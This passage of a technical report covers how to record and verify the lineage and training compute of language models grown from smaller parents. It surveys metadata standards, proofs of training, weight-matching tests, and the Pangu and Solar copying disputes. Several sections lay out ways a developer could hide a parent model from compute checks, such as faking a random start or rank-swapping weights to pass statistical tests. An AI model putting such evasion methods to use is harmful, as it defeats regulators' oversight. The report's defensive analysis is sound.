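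Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. With only the published information, one file matched. With two more details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. One was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it computes a × b + c, and the other was the number format of each tensor. The publisher had labeled the files with the names of standard presets but had stored some tensors in other formats. For one model, they could rebuild none of the 23 published versions from the label alone, but could rebuild all 23 once they had the list of formats.

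A growth record probably needs the same level of detail. Like a preset name, "depth up-scaled from Mistral 7B" is only a label. It omits how many layers the developer trimmed and where the copies went, so the record should contain the map from source layers to new ones.

The effect of rounding depends on the operator. Stacking and interposition only copy numbers, so they should give the same bytes on any machine. HyperCloning halves weights, which is exact in binary floating point except for extremely small numbers. Operators that add up many terms, such as LiGO's matrix products, can give results that differ in the last digit because different chips add the terms in different orders. For these, the developer would have to record the hardware and libraries too, or the checker would have to allow a small tolerance.

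An attacker can exploit a tolerance. Liu and Tsai changed a quantized model's answer to a test prompt with edits small enough to pass statistical checks that allow for legitimate rounding differences. This is a serious security problem, but it matters less for counting compute, because a long unrecorded training run would probably cause larger differences than rounding does.

#### Learned coefficients

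The quantization results suggest that a checker would fail to reproduce LiGO's learned coefficients by repeating the short training that produced them. Some quantized files depend on a calibration file, which the publisher makes by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model, text and software release, none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. They conclude that the publisher must supply the original calibration file and include its hash in the record. A developer who uses LiGO should likewise supply the original coefficients and record their hash. The coefficients take up little space, about 19 megabytes for the 4.7 million in the toy example at four bytes each.

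#### Number formats and file contents

Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release 16-bit ones. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.1 becomes about 0.1001. The two files therefore have different hashes, although they come from the same checkpoint. The conversion needs its own edge in the graph, recorded as using almost no compute. Without it, a grown model built from the 32-bit file would appear to have no connection to the published parent. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce such a conversion in only one repository, and their result matched bit for bit.

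Hashing the weights is also better than hashing the whole file. In the quantization tests, the software sometimes wrote a local file path into the output, which would have changed the file's hash even when every weight matched.

#### Optimizer state

If the developer carries over the optimizer's running averages, the record also needs the rule for doing so, such as copying them with each layer or starting them at zero for copied units. A checker needs the resulting optimizer state to replay the first training steps after growth. Hashing the weights and the optimizer state separately lets people who have only the released weights check those weights.

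### Adding up compute over the graph

To find a model's cumulative compute, start at its node and follow the edges backward to collect every ancestor. Then add up the compute recorded at each distinct node, including the model's own. The method matters when two branches from one parent meet again. Suppose a developer grows a model, trains two copies of it on different data, and merges them into a mixture-of-experts model with two experts per layer, one of them active:

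| Checkpoint | Made from | Operation | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random weights | Training 35 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| B | A | Growth to 70 billion parameters | Negligible |
| C | B | Training on 5 trillion tokens of code | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| D | B | Training on 5 trillion tokens of mathematics | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| E | C and D | Merging | Negligible |
| F | E | Training 70 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ |

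The total for F is 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the records gave only a cumulative total for each model, an accountant might add the totals for C and D, which are 6.3 × 10²⁴ each, to the last stage's compute. The result, 1.3 × 10²⁵, counts A's compute twice and wrongly puts F above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Hashes identify A as the same checkpoint in both branches, even if different companies trained C and D. If the developer hasn't disclosed A's training compute, the node should contain an estimate and the parameter and token counts behind it, so that a later correction carries through to every descendant.

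### What existing records can express

Most open models have some lineage information on their download pages. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for model descriptions on the company's hub, explains a base_model field, which names one or more parents. The hub infers the relationship, or the developer sets it, from four options: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. None of them means growth, and the field has no place for a layer map. It identifies the parent by repository name rather than by hash, so it doesn't show which version of the files the developer used.

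In *Add base_model*, a discussion on the hub, one of the hub's maintainers writes that the team considered a finer classification of operations but didn't build it. Another participant mentions Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct as an example of a merge. Its creator made it by repeating layers of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is depth expansion. A reader who sees "merge" would expect several parents of the same size, not one smaller parent.

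Developers fill in these fields voluntarily. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Witness Overlap* that such metadata "may be incomplete, inconsistent, or missing", but they had to use it to label the parents and children in their study of 176 language models because there was no better public record.

Government registries could require more. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries that would record each model's parameter count, a high-level description of its architecture, and the compute used in training, retraining and post-training. These entries would show that two models differ in shape, and the registry could group them into a family, but the proposed list has no entry for the operation that turned one into the other. The proposal requires registration only for frontier models, and only before deployment, so a small parent that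 its developer never released could stay out of the registry.

In model signing, the developer signs a list of the released files' hashes, which shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. The signature doesn't cover how the developer made the weights, so it doesn't show which earlier model, if any, they were grown from.

Bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components, come closer. Companies already use them to find software with known security flaws. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements for AI systems. They include a hash of the model, its parameter count and architecture, and a description of its lineage, with fine-tuning and distillation as examples. A bill can also state that one component is "largely derived from" another. A developer could describe growth in the free text,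 but software can't replay that description. None of the elements covers training compute, and the list is voluntary.

CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials format that Ecma (2025) adopted as a standard, has a better place for a growth edge. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* lists an ancestor for a speech model, with links to the ancestor's model card and to a separate "formulation" record of how its developers made it. A formulation record for a grown model could contain the operator, the layer map and the seed. The example doesn't include these, and two developers might name them differently.

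| Record | Parent | Shape | Growth operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model field on a hub | Named by repository | Not in the field | No suitable option |
| Proposed national registry | Perhaps in the same family | Size and rough architecture | No entry |
| Signed model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| G7 minimum elements | Description or "derived from" | Size and architecture | Free text only |
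| CycloneDX | Listed as an ancestor | Architecture | Possible in a linked record |

Quantization has had the same gap, and a draft for the Internet's standards body, the IETF, partly fills it. According to Liu and Tsai, the draft records hashes of the source weights, the quantized model and the conversion tool. The same record, with a grown model in place of the quantized one, would provide most of a growth edge. But a checker can't learn from a tool's hash how to rebuild it on another machine, and the hash leaves out the inputs. Liu and Tsai recommend a profile for existing formats that makes the missing entries mandatory. For growth, such a profile would need at least a layer or unit map.

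### Joining proofs of training at a growth step

All these records rely on the developer to report training compute truthfully. Researchers working on proofs of training are trying to make those reports checkable. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data used for training between them. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the idea to rules on large training runs, where a checker could also use a valid transcript to tell whether the run complied with limits on compute.

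Unlike repeating a growth step, repeating a training run doesn't give exactly the same weights, because tiny hardware differences accumulate. *Proof-of-Learning* repeated a whole image-classifier run with the same starting weights and data order, and the final weights were almost as far from the original ones as a separately trained model's would be. Repeating one step at a time gave errors of about 0.1% of that distance. Checkers therefore replay short segments and accept small differences.

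They also check only a sample. *SciCheck* (2026) has the developer commit to the checkpoint hashes, then picks the segments to check using a random number generated afterwards, so the developer can't prepare only those segments. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a test that needs less compute. A model fits data it has just seen unusually well, so a checker can test whether a checkpoint was trained on the claimed data. The paper's checks add as little as 1.3% to training compute. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, which made training a 2-billion-parameter model take up to 1.19 times as long.

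None of these methods has an operation for growth, and some of their calculations assume a fixed shape. *Proof-of-Learning* uses the distance between successive checkpoints to decide which segments to replay, and that distance is undefined if the checkpoints have different numbers of weights. Liu and Sharma compute the fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix of matching width, so widening the model would require a new fixed matrix.

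The simplest solution is to end one proof at the parent and start another at the grown model, with a growth edge between them. *Proof-of-Learning* already requires developers who start from trained weights to supply a proof for the earlier model too, which it calls a chain of trust. Adding a growth edge to this chain is this report's inference. The edge needs no new cryptography, because the parent's hash is already at the end of the first proof and the grown model's hash is at the start of the second.

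A longer chain of honest proofs is more likely to fail verification. If each proof has a 95% chance of passing, a chain of three has a 0.95³ chance, or about 86%. Growth steps needn't add to this risk if the growth operator can be replayed exactly. A checker should replay every growth step rather than rely on random sampling, because in a run with 1,000 segments and one growth step, a sample of 20 transitions would include the growth step only about 2% of the time.

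### Missing ancestors and claims of a random start

Replaying every entry in a record can show that the entries are correct, but not that the developer left nothing out. Chips that sign the hash of each checkpoint they process could make the entries more trustworthy. However, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that such attestation shifts trust to whoever controls the attesting system.

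A developer who wants to understate compute gains most by omitting the start of the chain. If the record begins at the grown model and describes its weights as random, the parent's compute is left out. *Proof-of-Learning* considers a similar trick, in which someone steals a model, trains it for a few more steps and attributes its quality to a "lucky" initialization. In both cases the later training is genuine and passes every replay, so a checker has to test the starting checkpoint.

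The developer should commit to that checkpoint by publishing its hash before training begins. This prevents anyone from replacing it later, but doesn't show that the weights are random. The easiest further test is to measure the loss before the first update. A language model with small random weights gives nearly equal probability to every token, so its loss is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size:

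L₀ ≈ ln V

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ln V is 10.4. In the *bert2BERT* experiments, the fully random network had a loss of 10.42, close to the ln V of 10.33 for BERT's vocabulary of about 30,500 tokens. The grown models started at 6.45 or below. A loss far below ln V before any training is strong evidence that the weights came from an earlier trained model.

A loss near ln V is much weaker evidence of a random start. A developer could grow a model and then replace its final vocabulary matrix with small random numbers, which would make the first predictions nearly uniform but leave every layer intact. The loss would probably then fall unusually fast, as it did after Mallik and colleagues shrank and padded their parents' weights. To detect this, a checker could briefly train a model of the same shape from known random weights and compare the two loss curves. These conclusions about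 the loss are inferences, since no published study seems to have tried the test on a developer who was hiding a parent.

*Proof-of-Learning* tests the weights directly, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the values in each layer with the distribution the developer claims to have drawn them from. The test is very sensitive to ordinary training. One small image classifier failed it after an average of seven updates and another after a single update, when both were still barely better than guessing.

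But the test checks only which values occur in a layer, not how they are arranged. Someone could rank the weights in each of the parent's layers and replace each weight with the value of the same rank from a random sample. Each layer would then pass the test, and would probably keep much of what it had learned, because large weights would stay large and small ones small. This attack is hypothetical, but Choi and colleagues report that earlier researchers had already exploited the looseness of such tests.

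They propose a stronger approach, in which the developer commits to the random seed in advance. A checker can then regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the committed checkpoint. The seed is only a few bytes long, so nobody could find one that produces billions of trained weights. As with noise in a growth operator, the record must identify the random number generator and its version, or an honest developer could fail the check.

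A developer might still commit to a random checkpoint and swap in the grown weights soon after. The check in *Proof-of-Learning* suits this case because it replays the segments with the largest weight changes first. Swapping in a trained model would probably change the weights far more than a few training steps could. To avoid standing out, the developer would have to spread the change over many segments, and each of those would fail if a checker replayed it.

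These checks work only if the developer saved the right material from the start. *Training Leaves Traces* notes that checkpoints that are already public lack the training transcripts needed for a proof of learning, so an outside investigator has little besides the weights.

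## Finding a smaller ancestor in a grown model's weights

Without a lineage record, an investigator who has both models' weights can still test whether the models share an origin. Weights are better evidence than behavior, because unrelated models trained on similar data can give similar answers. Growth usually changes the tensors' shapes or positions, though, so the investigator can't simply compare the two files tensor by tensor.

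### What still matches after growth

Layer 25 of SOLAR 10.7B began as layer 9 of Mistral 7B. A position-by-position comparison would pair it with Mistral's layer 25 and leave SOLAR's last 16 layers unmatched. Upcycling disrupts this comparison less because the attention blocks and vocabulary matrices keep their places and shapes, but each converted feed-forward block has several counterparts in the larger model.

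Other evidence of the parent can survive growth. A checker who matches a layer to its source in the parent can still see the resemblance. Copies of the same layer may also resemble each other within the grown model, which a checker can detect without access to the parent. The two models may also produce similar activations on the same text, even if their shapes differ.

### Matching entries and layers

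Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, look for matching structure in the weights alone. Their test, MDIR, starts with the vocabulary matrix, which has one row per token and one column per entry of the residual stream. In two models that started from different random weights, entry 17 of one has nothing to do with entry 17 of the other. If one model inherited its weights from the other, the entries should still correspond after further training. The test has four steps:

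1. Keep only the rows for tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Compute the rotation U that best turns one matrix into the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of entries, P, that comes closest to this rotation, and add up the agreement over all n entries: c = Tr(PUᵀ). The maximum is n.
4. Bound the probability that unrelated models would agree this well: p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2).

The factor n! corrects for the number of possible pairings, since the test uses the best one. For a model with 896 entries, the bound drops below 1 only when c exceeds about 102. In related models, c is often 0.4n or more, so the exponential term far outweighs n! and p is extremely small.

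Training preserves the correspondence because rotating the whole residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the model's outputs the same. The loss therefore has no slope along such a rotation, so gradient descent doesn't push the weights that way. This argument is exact only for some optimizers, not including Adam. Zhang and Goldstein still found strong matches in models trained on trillions of further tokens with a version of Adam.

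On LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such tests, Zhang and Goldstein report 100% accuracy, compared with 81.2–99.6% for four earlier methods. LeaFBench lacks models grown in depth, so they added 25 models of their own choosing. The test correctly linked two upcycled models to their dense parents. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and its parent Qwen1.5-1.8B, the p-value was 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. The test found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which different companies developed independently.

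For models of different depths, the test compares one attention matrix from every layer of the first model with the same matrix from every layer of the second. When applied to SOLAR and Mistral 7B, it correctly matched SOLAR's layers to Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. A checker could therefore reconstruct a layer map missing from a lineage record. However, upcycling and depth growth don't change a model's width, and none of the 25 models was grown in width. The closest case is a reduction in width. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, keeping about half of the stream's entries, and the test linked the two models with p = 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸.

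A developer who grows a model for a new language may also replace its vocabulary. To check whether the test still works after such a change, Zhang and Goldstein gave a half-billion-parameter Qwen model a new tokenizer and a vocabulary matrix of zeros, kept the other weights, and trained it on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, too low to count as a match. It rose to 179.6 (p = 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰) by 3.3 billion tokens and was 325.9 at the end of training. Training alongside the inherited layers evidently brought the new matrix into the parent's coordinates.

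These tiny probabilities rule out a coincidence between independent random starts, but they don't show that one model inherited anything the other had learned. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random seeds on two datasets, and the test matched the models that shared a seed, regardless of which dataset they were trained on. Two developers who use the same code and default seed could in principle produce a match without either having seen the other's model.

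### Comparing patterns of activity

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares two models by running them on the same ten passages of text and recording the activity at the output of a transformer block. Independent component analysis then groups each model's units into 64 networks whose units tend to be active together. For each network, the test averages the units' activity at each token, which gives a curve over the passage. It correlates every curve from one model with every curve from the other, averages each pair's correlations over the passages, and takes the highest of the 64 × 64 averages as the score. The models can differ in width and depth because the test compares curves over the same text.

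The comparison includes SOLAR and Mistral-11B, the community model grown from Mistral 7B in the same way. The last column gives the score from REEF, an earlier test that compares the models' internal representations as a whole.

| Pair | Relationship | FNF | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and SOLAR 10.7B | Parent and grown model | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral-11B | Parent and grown model | 0.58 | 0.99 |
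| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | Same family | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B | Different families | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | Different families | 0.26 | 0.86 |

REEF scores an unrelated pair at 0.86 and SOLAR with its parent at 0.32, so no threshold could correctly separate related from unrelated pairs here. FNF puts these pairs in a sensible order, but the gap between 0.46 and 0.38 is narrow for a test whose score is the best of 4,096 correlations. Liu and colleagues report scores for a few dozen pairs but no error rates.

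The score for SOLAR and Mistral is about the same as the score for two generations of Qwen. Models in one family can share data, a tokenizer and training methods without sharing weights, so a score of 0.57 doesn't show whether two models share weights. It would be a good reason to test the weights themselves.

### Residual signatures

*Training Leaves Traces* describes a test with better measured performance and a much narrower range. For each feed-forward block, it multiplies the output matrix by the input matrix:

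M = W_out W_in

The product has d rows and d columns, and it doesn't depend on the order of the block's inner units. In trained models with a residual stream, M usually has a strong component along the identity matrix, whether or not the models are related. The test removes that component,

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

and compares what is left. It computes the cosine similarity between every block of one model and every block of the other, finds the best one-to-one pairing of blocks, and averages the similarities. Removing the shared component cut the similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

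The paper tests this on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of 30-million-parameter language models. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, was 1.0 on both sets. Among the language models, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855 and the highest for a non-descendant was 0.004. Student models trained from fresh weights on a model's outputs averaged 0.002. The European Commission's guidelines make the same distinction between reused weights and distillation.

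A perfect score on so few pairs is limited evidence that the test is reliable. The test classifies two models as related if their score is higher than the reference model's score with every independently trained model. With n independent models, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1), provided they are a fair sample. The paper found seven with the same shape as Llama 2 7B, so the test guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most one in eight. The true rate is probably much lower, because all seven scored 0.0004 or less, far below any descendant.

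The test can only compare models with the same depth and width, which excludes SOLAR and every other model that gained layers or wider vectors. It could still help trace a grown model's later history, for example by confirming that a chat model descends from a known grown checkpoint. Upcycling doesn't change depth or width, so one could try comparing each expert's product with that of the parent's block. The benchmarks contain no mixture-of-experts models, so how well this would work is unknown.

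### How far the traces fade

Two of these tests cover Code Llama, which is Llama 2 7B after another 500 billion tokens of training. Its residual signature score against Llama 2 fell to 0.336, while lightly fine-tuned relatives stayed above 0.99. On FNF it still scored 0.92 against the chat version of Llama 2. The residual signature score is lower but distinguishes Code Llama from unrelated models more clearly. It is more than 800 times the highest score of any unrelated model on that test, whereas unrelated models with Llama 2's architecture reach 0.30 on FNF.

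The amount of later training doesn't predict the loss of signal very well. On FNF, a relative trained on 700 billion further tokens scored 0.83, while one trained on 370 million scored 0.60. The training data and learning rate may matter as much as the amount of training.

None of these models changed shape, and nobody seems to have measured the same trace at several points after growth in language models that did. The best evidence comes from image models. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) grew vision transformers from 4 layers to 24, copying four layers at a time, and looked for traces in the finished models. In a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, the copies were easy to find after 50,000 steps. With gradual stacking, which copies the last layers, the last two groups of four layers had the most similar weights. With MIDAS and LIDAS, which copy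 from the middle, the two central groups were the most similar. An inspector could therefore have located the last copy from the finished model's weights, without seeing the smaller model it grew from.

They then trained a stacked model for 500,000 steps, with all the growth in the first 50,000. The similarity between the copied groups weakened until the pattern looked much like the one in a model trained at full depth from the start. The way the model processed images changed less. At the end of training, the first layer in each group of four still attended broadly across the image, and the third still attended to small regions.

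So a grown model can still show a pattern from its growth after its copied weights have drifted apart. The cycle doesn't prove that a model was grown, because looped language models show a similar one. Its absence proves little too, since Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found no such pronounced cycle in grown models that learned by self-distillation. The cycle also only suggests how a model grew, and a checker needs a candidate parent to identify what it grew from.

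### Which model came first

All the tests so far give the same result if the two models are swapped, so they can't show which one is the ancestor. Size doesn't settle the order either, because pruning makes a smaller model from a larger one. For example, Llama-3.2-1B descends from a model eight times its size.

Witness Overlap, the method of Li and colleagues, finds which of two related models is the parent by comparing both with a third relative. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one parent into two children. In the simplest case the two updates are unrelated, so in a space with billions of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular. The parent can then be placed at (0, 0) and the children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children have a cosine of 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the sibling are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), which have a cosine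 of 0.71 because the direction to the sibling points partly toward the parent. The model with the lower cosine is therefore the likely parent.

Real models behave much like this. Across 176 language models in 16 families, the average cosine was 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child. The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions with a single third model as witness, and in 99.4% when averaging over all available witnesses. Two earlier methods that use only the pair were correct in 76.9% and 74.4% of decisions. The method tends to fail when the child has moved much less than the witness, or when both have moved in similar directions. Any errors in the Hugging Face labels would also affect these figures.

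The method subtracts one model's weights from another's, so the weights must have the same shapes. It therefore can't show which model is the parent across a growth step, but it can do so among models of the same size before or after that step. If an investigator finds ten fine-tuned versions of a grown model, the method can identify the one that the others came from, which is the best one to compare with a suspected smaller parent.

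A map of matching layers may show whether the larger model was grown from the smaller one or the smaller one was pruned from the larger. In SOLAR, two different layers match each of Mistral's 16 middle layers, which is what copying produces. Pruning could explain this only if SOLAR already contained near-duplicate layers before it was cut down to Mistral. In Llama-3.2-1B, each of the 16 layers matches a different layer of the larger model: the first six, the last three, and every third one in between. This pattern fits pruning, but it would also fit growth by inserting entirely new layers. Inferring growth from duplicate layers is reasonable, but the published tests don't measure how often that inference would be wrong.

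### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

On 4 July 2025, someone using the name HonestAGI posted a report on GitHub about Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that Huawei had released days earlier. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the report's claim of an "extraordinary correlation" between the model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. If the claim were true, Pangu Pro MoE would be a case of upcycling, since the Qwen model is dense and about a fifth of the size.

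According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, the report cited as evidence a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters. It also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. According to Reuters, the lab said it had not made Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, and that Huawei had used its own Ascend chips for the training. On the copyright notice, the lab said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder noted that the report later disappeared from GitHub but that an archived copy remained.

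The notice is evidence about code, and developers routinely reuse open-source code to run models with entirely different weights. The correlation is harder to judge. Zhang and Goldstein tested the method from a paper with the same title as the HonestAGI report, and it was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 99.2% of related ones. These results are a reason to take the claim seriously, but a 1% false-positive rate matters a great deal if the accuser found the pair by searching through many models. Comparing one new model with 200 unrelated ones would produce about two false matches on average.

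The rate also comes from a benchmark without models grown in depth, and it may not carry over to a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model five times its size. The figure of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated pairs of that kind score. Zhang and Goldstein include Pangu Pro MoE among their 25 models, but list it under "unclear origin" and give no verdict in their text. The public evidence doesn't settle the question. Logs and checkpoints from the start of Huawei's run could settle it better than another correlation.

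### Solar Open and GLM

The second dispute involved Upstage, which had made SOLAR 10.7B. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalization scales, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The charge was serious because Upstage had built the model with computing resources from a government-supported project.

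Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded at an on-site verification meeting in Seoul that Upstage had trained the model from scratch and that the similarity was a statistical illusion, KoreaTechDesk reported. Kim added that the scales in question make up about 0.0004% of the model, a remark Asia Business Daily also carried. According to Digital Today, Kim said that a model trained from scratch may borrow ideas about architecture or the style of inference code, but not another model's trained weights.

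Sionic AI, which had made the accusation, then checked its claim more carefully in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It explains that normalization scales start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) vary in exactly opposite ways, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is −1.

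Sionic AI applied both measures to Solar Open, GLM, and two models that could serve as controls. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is an unrelated model from Microsoft.

| Pair | Raw cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

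By the original measure, Solar Open and GLM were each more similar to Microsoft's model than to each other. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case the layers had shifted. Matching layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 and mismatched ones 0.940, so there was no sign that particular layers corresponded. The company withdrew its technical conclusion but noted that normalization scales alone can't show whether one model was derived from the other. The dispute ended within days, and Korea's science minister thanked both chief executives.

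The false alarm came from a property that nearly all models share, and a single comparison with an unrelated model would have exposed the mistake. Residual signatures also need a correction, because training gives even unrelated models a common component that must be removed for the comparison to be meaningful.

### What a match says about compute

Even if a test shows beyond reasonable doubt that a 70-billion-parameter model is related to a published 35-billion-parameter one, its score doesn't measure how much compute was used before the model was grown. The score depends on how much of the parent's structure survived, which reflects the training after growth more than the training before it. Two models that share only a random seed would also match, although neither inherited any training from the other.

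The investigator has to estimate the parent's compute separately, from its published size and token count. This estimate assumes the developer grew the published version and not an earlier checkpoint, which would have taken less compute to train. Both checkpoints would probably match the grown model strongly, and none of these tests is designed to distinguish them. The published model and the grown model might also both descend from an earlier checkpoint that was never released.

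If the parent checkpoint never left the developer's servers, investigators may have nothing to compare the grown model with. Failing to find a match among public models is therefore weak evidence that the developer started from random weights. If there is a match, a regulator can ask the developer which checkpoint it grew and how much compute had gone into that checkpoint before it was grown.
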